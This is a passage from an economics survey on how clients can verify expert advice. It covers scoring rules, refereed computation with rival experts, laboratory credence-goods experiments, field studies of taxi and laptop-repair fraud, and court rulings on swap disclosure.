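An honest report earns the mechanic the most on average, but only by a small margin. A report that differs from his true estimate by d costs him d² on average, so saying 0.9 when he believes 0.7 costs him 0.04. The scheme fails if overclaiming earns him more than 0.04 elsewhere. Suppose that saying 0.9 would persuade the driver to buy a new gearbox, on which he makes a profit of 200. To keep him honest, she would have to multiply the payments by more than 5,000, and would then owe an honest mechanic about 3,950 on average. She could charge him a fixed fee to offset this, but he would then risk losing money on an honest forecast.

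Scoring can also give an expert little reason to investigate. A mechanic who says 0.5 without looking at the car gets 0.75 for certain, and finding out that the true figure is 0.7 would earn him only 0.04 more on average. And if the driver replaces the gearbox, she will never learn whether the old one would have failed, so she can't work out what she owes. Scoring is better suited to events that the client will observe whatever she decides.

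Azar and Micali apply the idea to computation. Suppose the value of a contract depends on 40 yes-or-no events, which makes about 1.1 trillion scenarios, and the client asks a bank what share of them would lose her money. She picks one scenario by tossing 40 coins, works out whether she loses money in it, and pays the bank according to the scoring rule. The bank earns the most on average by giving the exact share, even though she never verifies it. But if the true share is 30% and the bank says 31%, it loses an average of only a ten-thousandth of the maximum payment, or ten cents if the maximum is $1,000.

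Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, design payment schemes in which any wrong answer costs the expert at least a set amount. The client still has to know how much the expert could gain from misleading her.

### Two experts who disagree

If the client can hire a second, rival expert, she can catch the bank's error in the count of losing scenarios. When the rival disputes the bank's total, the bank has to say how many losing scenarios are in each half of the list. If the total is false, at least one of these two figures must also be false, and the rival points out a false one. The bank then splits that half in the same way. After 40 rounds a single scenario is left, and the client works out for herself whether the contract loses money in it. If the bank was right all along, this last check shows that the rival was wrong. *Refereed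 Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) uses this procedure as a building block.

*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) applies the same idea to long calculations. Suppose two consultants run the same pension model on the same data for a million steps and get different results. The client asks each for a fingerprint of the model after 500,000 steps, which is a short code computed from all its numbers at that point. If the fingerprints match, the first disagreement comes later, and otherwise it comes earlier. The client keeps halving the range this way, and after about twenty rounds finds a single step where the consultants agree on the numbers before it but not after it. The client then carries out that step to see who is wrong. The fingerprints also stop either consultant from changing his claimed numbers partway through the comparison.

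Refereeing takes far less computation than producing a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verde* that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Their refereeing system for machine learning takes less than ten times as much as running the program, including the computation used by having two providers do the same work.

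The method can also reduce the number of physical experiments needed. *Refereed Learning* considers a client choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact, where checking one prediction takes an expensive experiment. With two rival experts, she needs only one experiment to pick a model whose error rate is almost as low as the better one's. With a single expert, she would have to check nearly every case to be as sure. The rivals may have to do an enormous amount of computing, though, and the paper proves that no general method can avoid this.

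The search for the first disputed step works only if honest experts always get identical results, which even computers don't do by default. Arun and colleagues explain that different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round the total differently, so they had to write software that fixes the order.

Human experts have more room for honest disagreement. When two banks value the same derivative differently, the search might lead to the default rate each bank assumed. The client would know exactly where they disagree but have no way to tell which bank is right.

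### When rivals want to hide the same thing

Two experts can defeat the scheme completely by colluding on the same false answer, because there is then no dispute to referee. *Specular* (2022), a paper on blockchain computation, notes that the client accepts a unanimous answer immediately, on the assumption that one of the experts is honest.

Letting more experts take part makes collusion harder. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a procedure in which one honest participant can defend a true result against many dishonest ones, with effort that grows only logarithmically with the number of dishonest participants. A cheater would therefore have to buy off everyone who might take part.

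Experts don't have to be inherently honest if they gain from exposing each other. *Refereed Learning* suggests that its guarantees often still hold when both experts are self-interested but want opposite results. It also mentions a refereeing protocol in commercial use that gives rivals a financial reason to be truthful.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) presents an economic model in which interested parties try to influence a decision by supplying information that the decision-maker can verify. Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need competition between these parties. For example, a buyer who knows that every machine has a test grade from 1 to 5 can treat a seller's silence as a 1. Sellers of grade 5 machines will then show their results, which gives sellers of grade 4 machines a reason to show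 theirs, and so on down. This doesn't work if the buyer has never heard of the grades, because the seller's silence won't seem suspicious.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition isn't generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, but is enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the condition as at least one party wanting the truth known, whatever it is.

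Rival experts help the weaker party if at least one of them gains by revealing what the others hide, which is a demanding condition. Suppose a farmer with soft ground needs wider wheels, and his workshop profits by not telling him. A rival that fits wide wheels as standard will tell him. But if every workshop makes money from refitting wheels later, none of them will, even without conspiring, so a third or fourth quote from the same trade wouldn't help. Before seeking a second opinion, the farmer should ask who would gain from telling him bad news.

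He can also create such a person by paying a bounty for any fault that he can confirm. In the earlier example, the workshop gained an extra 11 by keeping quiet about the wheels, and the farmer lost 21. The workshop would pay an inspector at most 11 to keep quiet, so a bounty of 15 beats any bribe and still leaves the farmer 6 better off than if he had never found out. The farmer can afford this bounty only because refitting the wheels late wastes 10. If the workshop gained everything the farmer lost, a bounty large enough to beat the bribe would use up all that he saved by learning of the fault.

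The workshop can also afford a much larger bribe if one inspector's report would reach all its customers. With a hundred farms on soft ground, keeping the inspector quiet is worth 1,100 to the workshop. No single farmer would pay more than 21 to get the inspector to report, so the farmers would have to fund the bounty together.

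## Laboratory experiments with human experts and clients

A workshop may mention a fault even when it could profit by hiding it, and a client may stay when they ought to leave. To find out what people do, economists have paid students to play experts and clients. Most of these experiments use a version of the same game about credence goods, which are services whose buyers can't tell even afterwards whether they needed them.

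### The credence-goods game

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) describes a version in which four experts compete for four clients. Each client is equally likely to have a large or a small problem and doesn't know which she has. A cure is worth 10 to her, and she gets 1.6 if she stays out of the market.

Each expert posts two whole-number prices, one for a large treatment and one for a small treatment. The large treatment costs him 6 and cures either a large or a small problem. The small treatment costs him 2 and cures only a small problem. The client picks an expert and has to accept whatever he does. The expert finds out which problem she has, treats her and sends a bill. An expert without clients earns nothing.

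He can cheat her in three ways:

- **Undertreatment:** he gives the small treatment for a large problem, so she pays and stays uncured.
- **Overtreatment:** he gives the large treatment for a small problem.
- **Overcharging:** he gives the small treatment but bills her for the large one.

Without rules, a selfish expert always gives the small treatment and charges the higher price. This cures half the clients, so his service is worth 5 on average. A client who expects this will pay at most 3, since a price of 4 would leave her with 1, less than her outside option. At a price of 3, she gets 2 on average and the expert earns 1. The four pairs earn 12 in total.

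Under liability, the expert has to cure the client. He still bills everyone at the higher price, but he uses the large treatment only when the client needs it, so his average cost is 4. Competition drives the higher price down to 5, which leaves him a profit of 1 and the client 5. Total income is 24, the most the market can produce.

Under verifiability, the client can see which treatment she got, so the expert can't bill her for the other one. The predicted prices are 3 for the small treatment and 7 for the large one. The client again gets 5 on average, the expert earns 1, and total income is 24.

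### How equal markups remove the reason to cheat

At prices of 3 for the small treatment and 7 for the large one, the expert makes a profit of 1 on either, so he gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. Economists call this an equal markup. If he charged 6 and 8, he would make 4 on the small treatment and 2 on the large one, so he would earn more by undertreating. At 3 and 9 he would make 1 and 3, so he would earn more by overtreating.

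A client can tell from the price list whether the expert has a reason to cheat, and in which direction, if she knows that the large treatment costs him 4 more than the small one. If the prices are also 4 apart, he has no reason to cheat. If they are closer together, she should expect undertreatment, and if they are further apart, overtreatment. She doesn't need to know either cost by itself or anything about her own problem.

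Competition should then push experts towards equal markups, because an equal markup can give a client 5, while the best offer from an expert who always overtreats is worth 3 to her and the best offer from one who always undertreats is worth 2. Hu and Lei prove that, in their model, equal markups also produce the largest total gain when an outsider sets the prices and the expert discloses everything he finds.

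The argument's one weakness is that it assumes an expert with equal markups will be honest, although he has no reason either to cheat or to be honest.

### Liability worked and verifiability didn't

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) had 936 students play the game for 16 rounds. They tested 16 versions by switching four features on or off: liability, verifiability, competition between experts, and the client's ability to recognise experts she had dealt with before.

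In the simplest versions, each client met one randomly chosen expert per round, and an expert who didn't trade also got 1.6. Without a rival to undercut him, an expert can charge much more. Theory predicts a price of 8 under liability and prices of 6 and 10 under verifiability. Either way the client gets 2 and the expert 4, so the two rules should be equally good. With neither rule there should be no trade, because clients won't pay more than 3 and at that price an expert would rather not trade.

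The table shows what the students did. Each fraud rate covers only clients who traded and whom the expert could have cheated in that way.

| | No rules | Verifiability | Liability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Undertreatment | 53% | 60% | not possible | not possible |
| Overcharging | 88% | not possible | 75% | not possible |
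| Client's average income | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |
| Expert's average income | 2.69 | 2.58 | 3.44 | 3.10 |

Overtreatment was rare, at 6% or less in every column.

Liability raised the gains from trade more than fourfold. Verifiability had almost no effect on them, with or without liability. Without liability, clients earned less on average than the 1.6 they would have earned by never trading. They learned this slowly, and 32% still traded in the round after an expert undertreated them, compared with 57% after an expert cured them.

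The market without rules did better than the theory predicts because some experts were honest. In that market, 27% of the experts gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

Liability also lets the client work out the least she will end up with, even if the expert overcharges her, by subtracting the higher price from 10. Most experts overcharged, but their two prices were only about 2 apart on average, so overcharging cost clients little. Clients still got less than a quarter of the surplus under liability. Compared with staying out, they gained about 0.5 per round and experts gained about 1.8.

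Erlei, who also ran the game with AI experts, repeated it with people recruited online in the United States. They played one round under each rule and could choose among four experts. Liability helped again, but verifiability still did not.

### Why equal markups failed

Under verifiability, only about 4% of the price lists experts offered had equal markups, and about 95% had a bigger markup on the small treatment. The most common list, with a price of 6 for the small treatment and 8 for the large one, accounted for 38% of the total.

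Dulleck and colleagues point out that prices of 6 and 8 look fair. An honest expert charges 7 on average and has an average cost of 4, so he and the client get 3 each. But an expert can earn 4 by giving everyone the small treatment, and his clients then lose 1 on average. A client who judges the prices by how they appear to split the gain will like them, but checking the markups would show that they reward undertreatment.

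Even when experts posted equal markups, they overtreated 40% of the clients who had small problems. That figure rests on very few cases, since only about 30 of some 700 price lists had equal markups. A plausible explanation is that some experts resented earning less than their clients. Under the most common equal-markup list, with prices of 4 and 8, an honest expert earns 2 on a small problem and leaves the client with 6. If he overtreats her, they both end up with 2, so he can equalize their earnings without reducing his own.

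A companion study by the same three economists found that only a minority of experts cared only about their own income. Equal markups work well when experts are purely selfish, but they let a spiteful expert harm a client without losing any money. Liability is less vulnerable to spite because it prevents the expert from undertreating. If he overtreats a client whom he would have billed at the higher price anyway, he loses 4 of his own money and doesn't hurt her.

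### Reputation and competition

In some versions, clients could recognise experts they had met before but couldn't find out how other clients had fared. When neither rule applied, being able to recognise experts raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%. Undertreatment didn't fall. Experts earned more because clients trusted them more, but clients' earnings didn't rise.

One reason may be that the clients learned so little from experience. A client with a small problem is cured even by an expert who gives everyone the small treatment. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Steffen Huck and colleagues in which buyers always discovered bad quality and reputation had a large effect.

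Letting clients choose among four experts changed much more, as the next table shows. In each cell, the first figure is for clients who met one expert and the second is for clients who could choose among four.

| | No rules | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who traded | 45% → 73% | 50% → 88% | 82% → 99% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 18% → 13% | 16% → 34% | 84% → 92% |
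| Client's average income | 1.00 → 1.21 | 1.06 → 2.18 | 2.12 → 4.56 |
| Expert's average income | 2.69 → 2.36 | 2.58 → 1.96 | 3.44 → 1.23 |

When experts were liable, competition gave clients nearly all of the surplus. Experts cut prices so far that they would have earned more by staying out of the market. With no rules, competition led clients to trade more often and pay less, but they still earned less than 1.6 because price competition did not stop undertreatment. So competition protected a client's share of the surplus only where a separate rule guaranteed that she would get what she paid for.

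Verifiability did a little better in this comparison than Dulleck and colleagues' verdict suggests. When clients could both choose among experts and recognise them, the share of the gain achieved was 46% with verifiability and 14% without it. Under competition, 3 and 7 also became the most common pair of prices, though only about one in ten price lists used it. Clients still did far worse with verifiability than under liability.

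Price competition may even increase fraud where experts could otherwise compete on reputation. In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) found significantly more fraud when experts set their own prices than when prices were fixed. They attribute this to falling prices, which leave experts less to gain from competing on quality.

### Second opinions

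A client who doubts a diagnosis can ask another expert. In an experiment reported in *Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016), overtreatment fell significantly when clients could pay for a second opinion. When second opinions were cheaper, clients bought significantly more of them, but overtreatment didn't fall any further.

The market as a whole gained only when second opinions were cheap. To see why, suppose an unnecessary treatment wastes 4, and 60 of every 100 clients pay 1 for a second opinion. They spend 60 in total, so second opinions must prevent more than 15 unnecessary treatments for the market to gain. If each opinion cost 0.25, preventing four would be enough.

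This laboratory result may not carry over to real shops. *On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2020) found that telling computer repairers about another expert's opinion neither improved repairs nor lowered prices.

### Clients who know more about their own problem

Many clients now look up their symptoms before they see an expert. Schneider, Meub and Bizer (2016) tested the effect of this with 276 students in *Consumer Information in a Market for Expert Services*. Experts had to cure any client they treated and couldn't misstate the treatment, so they could cheat only by overtreating. The small treatment had a fixed price of 5 and cost the expert 3, while the large one had a fixed price of 8 and cost 4. The expert earned 2 on the small treatment, 4 on the large one, and 1 if the client refused.

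A client who accepted the large treatment was left with 2. If she refused, she got 4 with a small problem and 1.6 with a large one. In one version, she knew only that the two problems were equally likely. In the other two, she learned before the visit whether her chance of a large problem was 20% or 80%, and the expert saw this information in only one of them.

| | No information | Expert sees it | Hidden from the expert |
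|---|---|---|---|
| Overtreatment of clients at 20% risk | – | 31% | 57% |
| Overtreatment of clients at 80% risk | – | 80% | 57% |
| Overtreatment of all clients | 59% | 56% | 57% |
| Large problems left untreated | 70% | 40% | 44% |
| Total income per market | 228 | 257 | 249 |

With honest experts and clients who trusted them, each market would have earned about 312.

Clients without information accepted only 29% of recommendations for the large treatment. Refusing was sensible because experts overtreated so often that it was worth about 2.5 on average, compared with 2 for accepting. These refusals made overtreatment slightly unprofitable, since it pays an expert only if more than a third of clients accept. But they also left most of the large problems untreated. A client who can't check a diagnosis can protect herself by refusing, but she will sometimes refuse a treatment she needs.

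Information made high-risk clients much more willing to accept, so experts cured more large problems and total income rose. The experts took much of the benefit. Low-risk clients earned more than uninformed clients, and high-risk clients earned less. Part of the gap between low-risk and high-risk clients would exist without any cheating, because large problems cost more to treat. With perfectly honest experts, low-risk clients would average 4.4 and high-risk clients 2.6.

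The effect on fraud is easier to interpret, because the overtreatment rates count only experts' choices for small problems. Experts cheated clients who expected bad news and were mostly honest with those who expected good news. Hiding the information evened out the rates without lowering the average, although the theory predicted it would cut overtreatment to 5%.

This suggests that a driver at a garage would do better to tell the mechanic she thinks the fault is minor if she has reason to, but to keep quiet if she fears it is serious. The advice would work less well if every driver followed it, because mechanics would learn to treat silence as a sign of fear.

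### Disclosed conflicts of interest

Another kind of disclosure tells the client about the expert's incentives. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had looked more closely sent them suggestions, and some of these advisers earned more if the estimates came out high. When the students learned about this conflict of interest, the advisers exaggerated more. The students discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the exaggeration, and ended up worse off than without the disclosure.

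The students knew from the warning which way the advice was biased, but not by how much. If an adviser responds to disclosure by adding 4 to his figure and the client subtracts only 2, her estimate ends up 2 further from the truth than it would have been without the disclosure. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect clients to discount the advice, or because they feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. A client can use the disclosure properly only if she has some independent idea of the right answer, and she went to the adviser because she lacked one.

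### More information, but not more intelligence

In all these experiments, the experts knew something their clients didn't, but they were no cleverer than their clients. Dulleck and colleagues assigned students to the role of expert at random. An expert's only advantage was knowing the size of the client's problem. He couldn't invent a third treatment, hide a clause in a contract or talk the client out of her doubts.

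The client knew the costs, the odds and every move open to the expert. Participants also had to show that they understood the game before they could play. In Erlei's online version, around 60% of those who started did not get through the comprehension questions. Real clients have passed no such test, and few of them know how much more a large repair costs a garage than a small one. Checking for equal markups was already failing in the laboratory, and it should therefore be even harder outside it.

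The stakes were also small. Students in the main experiment earned 14 euros on average, and an expert who posted prices of 6 and 8 under verifiability gained 50 cents each time he undertreated someone. More money might tempt some of the experts who stayed honest. But the experiment also lacked professional pride and the fear of losing a licence, which might discourage cheating, so it is hard to say whether real experts would cheat more or less.

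Some fraud depends on features that the game leaves out. Dulleck and colleagues note that overtreatment, which was very rare in their experiment, seems to be the main problem in medicine. There, outsiders often set the prices, and the markup can be larger on the bigger treatment. Insurers pay most of the bill, and a doctor who isn't sure of the diagnosis can avoid a lawsuit by overtreating. Undertreatment can also bring in more money later. In a model from *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025), a mechanic sells a cheap repair that he knows will fail, because the driver will probably find it easier to come back than to look for another mechanic.

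The most important result here is that liability worked, but the software enforced it by making it impossible for experts to undertreat. Outside the laboratory, as Dulleck and colleagues point out, a patient may be unable to prove that she is still in pain. The outcome may also depend on what she did after the treatment, so the expert can blame that instead.

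## Field studies and court cases on experts and lay clients

People who hire an expert often can't tell whether he cheated them, so asking clients about fraud reveals little. Some economists therefore create the fault themselves. If they loosen one part in a working laptop and take it to a shop, they know what an honest repair involves and can compare it with the bill.

### Taxi rides in Athens

Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, tested how drivers treat passengers who can't check the route or the fare. Five undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes, as Balafoutas (2013) explains in *Don't get taken for a ride*. They travelled in groups of three, each playing a different part:

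- **The local** gave the driver an address in Greek.
- **The Greek visitor** did the same, but added that he didn't know the city.
- **The foreigner** said what the visitor said, but in English. This suggested that he didn't know the fare rules either, which are the same throughout Greece.

An earlier version of the paper, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011), covers 174 rides and describes the method in more detail. The three passengers left a minute or two apart, each with a hidden GPS logger that recorded the route. The daytime fare was €1.16 plus €0.66 per kilometre, so the researchers could calculate what each passenger should have paid. The average ride was 12.9 kilometres, including about one unnecessary kilometre. In moving traffic, that kilometre accounts for 66 cents of a fare of roughly €9.70.

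Drivers tended to cheat passengers on whatever the passengers seemed unable to check. They took Greek visitors and foreigners on detours about twice as long as those of locals. They also charged about 20% of foreigners more than the correct fare for the distance, compared with about 5% of other passengers. Greek visitors, who knew the fare rules but not the streets, therefore got the longer detours but usually paid the correct fare for the distance driven.

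Most drivers were honest, however. The earlier version also reported that drivers took richer-looking passengers on longer detours, but the published paper, with twice as many rides, found no effect of apparent income.

Balafoutas advises clients to look informed, for example by using a navigation app in a taxi or learning a few technical terms before visiting a garage. The app also lets a passenger check the route, but the technical terms only make a customer seem informed, and a later experiment suggests that this can backfire.

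### Clients who diagnose their own laptops

For *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) loosened the memory modules in 12 identical laptops. A laptop in this state won't start and beeps several times. Websites that interpret the beeps list two likely causes, the memory and the much more expensive main board. A repairer who opens the case can see the problem at once and only has to push the modules back in.

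Researchers emailed shops in five German cities, varying one passage in the email, then sent someone to drop off a laptop. Of the shops they emailed, 117 provided a service.

| What the email added | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €38 |
| "I think it's the memory" (correct) | €45 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €50 | €47 |
| "I think it's the main board" (wrong) | €85 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €200 | €87 |

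One €450 bill inflates the figure for the wrong guess, which is €67 without it. Even so, the wrong guess and the high price limit raised prices by much more than chance would explain. The small increases after a correct guess or a low limit could be due to chance. About a third of the shops given a €50 limit charged more than that.

Of 30 repairers the researchers later surveyed, 28 said the fault was easy to diagnose, and 26 said a wrong guess probably or certainly would not lengthen the repair. But shops billed for needless extra work in 22% of cases after a wrong guess or a high limit, compared with 7% otherwise.

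A client who has looked up the beeps can't tell which of the two guesses is right. If half of such guesses are wrong, clients who mention one pay about €56 on average, €18 more than those who say nothing, even with the €450 bill excluded. Guessing right more often would reduce this loss but wouldn't save clients money, because a correct guess didn't lower the price. The result fits the laboratory finding that experts cheat clients who expect bad news, since a client who blames the main board evidently expects a large bill.

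It is less clear how much shops overcharged clients who said nothing. Kerschbamer and colleagues count any price above €36, the average diagnosis fee, as a sign of mistreatment, and 42% of shops charged more than that. But some of those shops may have had a higher diagnosis fee.

### Other clients' ratings

Choosing a shop by its online ratings worked better than offering a diagnosis. In a second round, Kerschbamer and colleagues took laptops with the same fault to 58 shops in Berlin. Shops rated above the median charged €43 on average, and those rated below it charged €60. The evidence is modest because each group had only 29 shops. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in this direction about one time in twenty.

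Ratings are informative even though reviewers can't tell whether they needed the repair they got. The researchers had assistants code about 3,000 reviews and found that the star ratings depended mainly on whether the staff were friendly and the repair worked. Shops that did well on these visible things also tended to charge less for what clients couldn't see.

That link holds only when the reviews are genuine. The review site Yelp uses software to pick out the reviews it considers reliable, and it recommended 23% of those for these shops. Favourable reviews were associated with lower prices if Yelp recommended them and with higher prices if it didn't. A client who looks only at star ratings may therefore choose a shop that wrote its own favourable reviews.

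Ratings also don't help a client who has already chosen a shop. Threatening to consult someone else may not help much either. Kerschbamer and colleagues cite an experiment in which patients told dentists that they had sent their X-rays to a website for a second opinion. Overtreatment fell only slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

### When someone else pays

A client who could check a bill may have no reason to if an insurer is paying. The University of Cologne's *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016) reports that Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter tested this in Austria with laptops whose memory they had destroyed. The repair should have taken no more than half an hour. Every client asked for a receipt, and half also said that an insurer would cover the cost.

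Shops charged an average of €70 to clients who paid the bill themselves and €129 to those with insurance. In five insured cases, shops carried out useless extra repairs, but longer billed time accounted for more of the difference in price, about 70%. Shops that itemised their time billed an average of 33 minutes without insurance and 61 minutes with it. When the researchers gave 15 shops a list of possible reasons for the difference, most chose the explanation that insured customers care less about keeping costs down.

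Economists call it second-degree moral hazard when a seller exploits the carelessness they expect from a buyer. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter studied this behaviour using taxi rides. Such exploitation is a particular danger for public bodies and pension funds, whose staff sign contracts with other people's money.

### What experts do for themselves

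Researchers can also compare the treatment experts give clients with the treatment they choose for themselves. Balafoutas and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Overtreatment could explain the gap, but doctors may also be healthier or more wary of surgery.

Estate agents sell their own homes as well as other people's. Suppose an agent keeps 1.5% of the sale price, and two more weeks of showings would raise the price by $5,000. Those two weeks would earn her $75 on a client's house and $5,000 on her own. Her commission is a linear contract of the kind Carroll recommends, but her share is too small to make the extra work worthwhile. If she values the extra time and effort at $500, she would need at least 10% of the gain.

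In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) found that real estate agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than comparable homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is about $11,000.

It is hard to decide which homes are comparable, because sales records list the number of bedrooms but may not mention a new kitchen. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, first found a similar premium of 3% to 4% in Phoenix and Atlanta. The premium disappeared when they took account of the wording of the listings. The published version, Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, concludes that earlier researchers had attributed the premium to better service when it was due to better houses.

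That conclusion may go slightly too far. Agents usually write the listings, so if an agent describes her own house more carefully, adjusting for the wording also removes part of the effect of her effort. Still, 3.7% is no longer a safe estimate of what clients lose.

### Complicated products and unread terms

In 2010 the French bank Crédit Agricole sold households a product called Fixeo, whose payout depended on a European share index. If the index was at or above its starting level after 18 months, the buyer got €112 for every €100 invested and the product ended. Otherwise it ran for three years, then paid €124 if the index was back at its starting level, €100 if the index was no more than 40% below that level, and less than €60 if it had fallen further.

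A careful buyer can work out what Fixeo pays in each case, but its value depends on how likely each case is. Suppose there is a 50% chance of the early payment of €112, a 10% chance of €124, a 25% chance of €100 and a 15% chance of a loss that leaves €50 on average. The average payment is then €100.90, a gain of less than 1% over about two years. Banks typically advertise the best case, which is 8% a year.

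Célérier and Vallée (2017), in *Catering to Investors Through Security Design*, studied about 55,000 such products sold in Europe between 2002 and 2010. They measured complexity partly by counting the features in each product's payment formula; Fixeo's has three. An earlier version, *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016), estimates the banks' hidden markup on 141 products tied to the same index. The markup averaged 0.76% of the investment per year and was 0.34 percentage points higher for each extra feature. Among about 5,300 products that had matured, annual returns were 0.4 percentage points lower for each extra feature.

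Célérier and Vallée doubt that products are complicated mainly to suit buyers who want an unusual mix of risks, because banks offered more complicated products when interest rates were low and a high advertised rate was most tempting. Savings banks, which mainly serve poorer and rural customers, also sold more complicated products than commercial banks did. The markup estimates come from a small sample, and the comparison of returns doesn't fully adjust for risk.

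Célérier and Vallée valued the products with commercial software and market data, so the markups were detectable, unlike the tampering that Arora and colleagues describe. Buyers could have hired someone to do the same valuation, but for a household investing a few thousand euros, the fee might have exceeded the markup.

Standard terms are easier to check than Fixeo, at least for anyone willing to read them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

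Some economists and judges have argued that it needn't matter if most buyers don't read the terms, because a few careful readers can protect everyone else. If a seller can't tell readers from non-readers, it has to offer everyone terms good enough to keep the readers. This works only if enough buyers read. A well-known example assumes that a third of buyers are informed, according to a 2009 version of the study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen. They estimated that losing every reader would have cost sellers less than adding one term that favours buyers, a promise of maintenance and support. That would probably still have been true with ten times as many readers.

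*Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler 2012) found that making contract terms more prominent had little effect on how many people read them, and that those who did read them were no less likely to buy. In NYU Law's *Focusing on the Fine Print*, Marotta-Wurgler calls disclosure in this setting "great in theory but a complete failure in practice".

### Disclosing what a swap is worth on the first day

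A long licence is a poor test of disclosure because the important terms are hard to find in it. In March 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice required a much shorter disclosure in *Ille v Deutsche Bank*.

Ille, a medium-sized maker of washroom supplies, had signed a five-year interest-rate swap with the bank in 2005. In a swap, two parties exchange interest payments on an agreed sum that neither of them hands over. Here the sum was €2 million. The bank paid 3% a year. Ille paid 1.5% in the first year and then a variable rate that could never fall below zero:

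new rate = previous rate + 3 × (threshold − spread).

The contract set the threshold, and the spread was the gap between the market's ten-year and two-year swap rates. Suppose the threshold is 1%. As long as the spread is also 1%, Ille keeps paying 1.5%. If the spread drops to 0.2% and stays there, the rate rises by 2.4 points at every reset, to 3.9%, 6.3% and 8.7%, because each increase is added to the previous rate. Ille could gain at most 3% a year, or €60,000, but its potential losses were unlimited. The spread narrowed, and in January 2007 Ille paid about €567,000 to get out of the contract.

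The swap had a market value of about minus €80,000 for Ille on the day it signed, because the bank had built its margin into the formula. The bank didn't disclose this. Ille could have gained at most €270,000 over the five years.

Two lower courts had rejected Ille's claim, but the Federal Court awarded it about €541,000 plus interest. The court held that a bank advising on such a complicated bet must give the client essentially the same understanding of the risk as the bank has. The bank also had to disclose the negative starting value, because this revealed its conflict of interest in advising Ille on a bet it had deliberately tilted in its own favour. Banks don't normally have to reveal their profit margins, but here the client could not have spotted the margin. In 2015, the court extended the disclosure duty to simpler swaps, except those that match a loan from the same bank.

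The starting value is a good candidate for disclosure because a client can use it without understanding the formula. Ille could have compared the €80,000 starting value with the most it could win. It could also have checked the figure by asking another bank how much it would charge to take over the contract.

The judgment relies on legal reasoning about whether clients would make such comparisons. The field evidence on disclosure is discouraging, though none of it concerns a single figure in euros. In the coin-jar experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, disclosing a conflict of interest left clients worse off. Sellers can also move their profit out of the disclosed figure. Célérier and Vallée suggest that a 2007 European rule requiring sellers to disclose their fees may have encouraged banks to hide markups inside the products.

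### Disclosing the odds

Two swaps can have the same starting value and very different risks. Suppose one costs a town €80,000 for certain, while another has an 80% chance of earning it €120,000 and a 20% chance of costing it €880,000. The town loses €80,000 on average with either swap, but only the second could wreck its budget.

In May 2020 Italy's Court of Cassation ruled on three swaps that the town of Cattolica had signed with Banca Nazionale del Lavoro in 2003 and 2004. The court held that such a contract is valid only if the two sides agreed on how much risk it involved, measured by objective and recognised methods. The town therefore had to see the swap's market value, any hidden costs and the probabilities of the different outcomes. The court also held that swaps which amount to borrowing, as they can when the bank pays cash at the start, need a vote of the elected council. Cattolica's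 executive had approved its swaps without one, and the court upheld a ruling that they were void.

A table of odds would have given Cattolica much more information than the starting value alone, but such a table is harder to check. If the bank puts the chance of a large loss at 5% and the loss happens, the town can't tell whether the bank lied or the town was unlucky. A town can use the table safely only if someone independent has looked at the assumptions behind it.

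Voiding contracts afterwards also lets a town keep a swap that is making money and go to court over one that is losing money. Banks that expect this will charge more or refuse to deal, which also hurts honest banks and careful towns. The court's requirements are sensible, but the judgment contains no evidence that towns with such a table make better decisions.

### Holding clients to what they signed

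English courts start from the contract. A bank that sells a swap to a business must not mislead it, but generally has no duty to advise it unless the bank takes one on. In *Crestsign v National Westminster Bank* (2014), a High Court judge found that a bank employee had recommended an unsuitable swap to a small property company, but the company lost because the bank's terms stated that it was not giving advice. In 2018 the Court of Appeal held that the Royal Bank of Scotland had no duty to show another property company, Property Alliance Group, its internal estimates of what leaving its swaps might cost.

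The argument for this approach is that both sides can rely on the document, and a client who wants advice can pay for it. It works for clients who know they need advice. Others are unlikely to read some of the terms, including the clause that removes the bank's responsibility.

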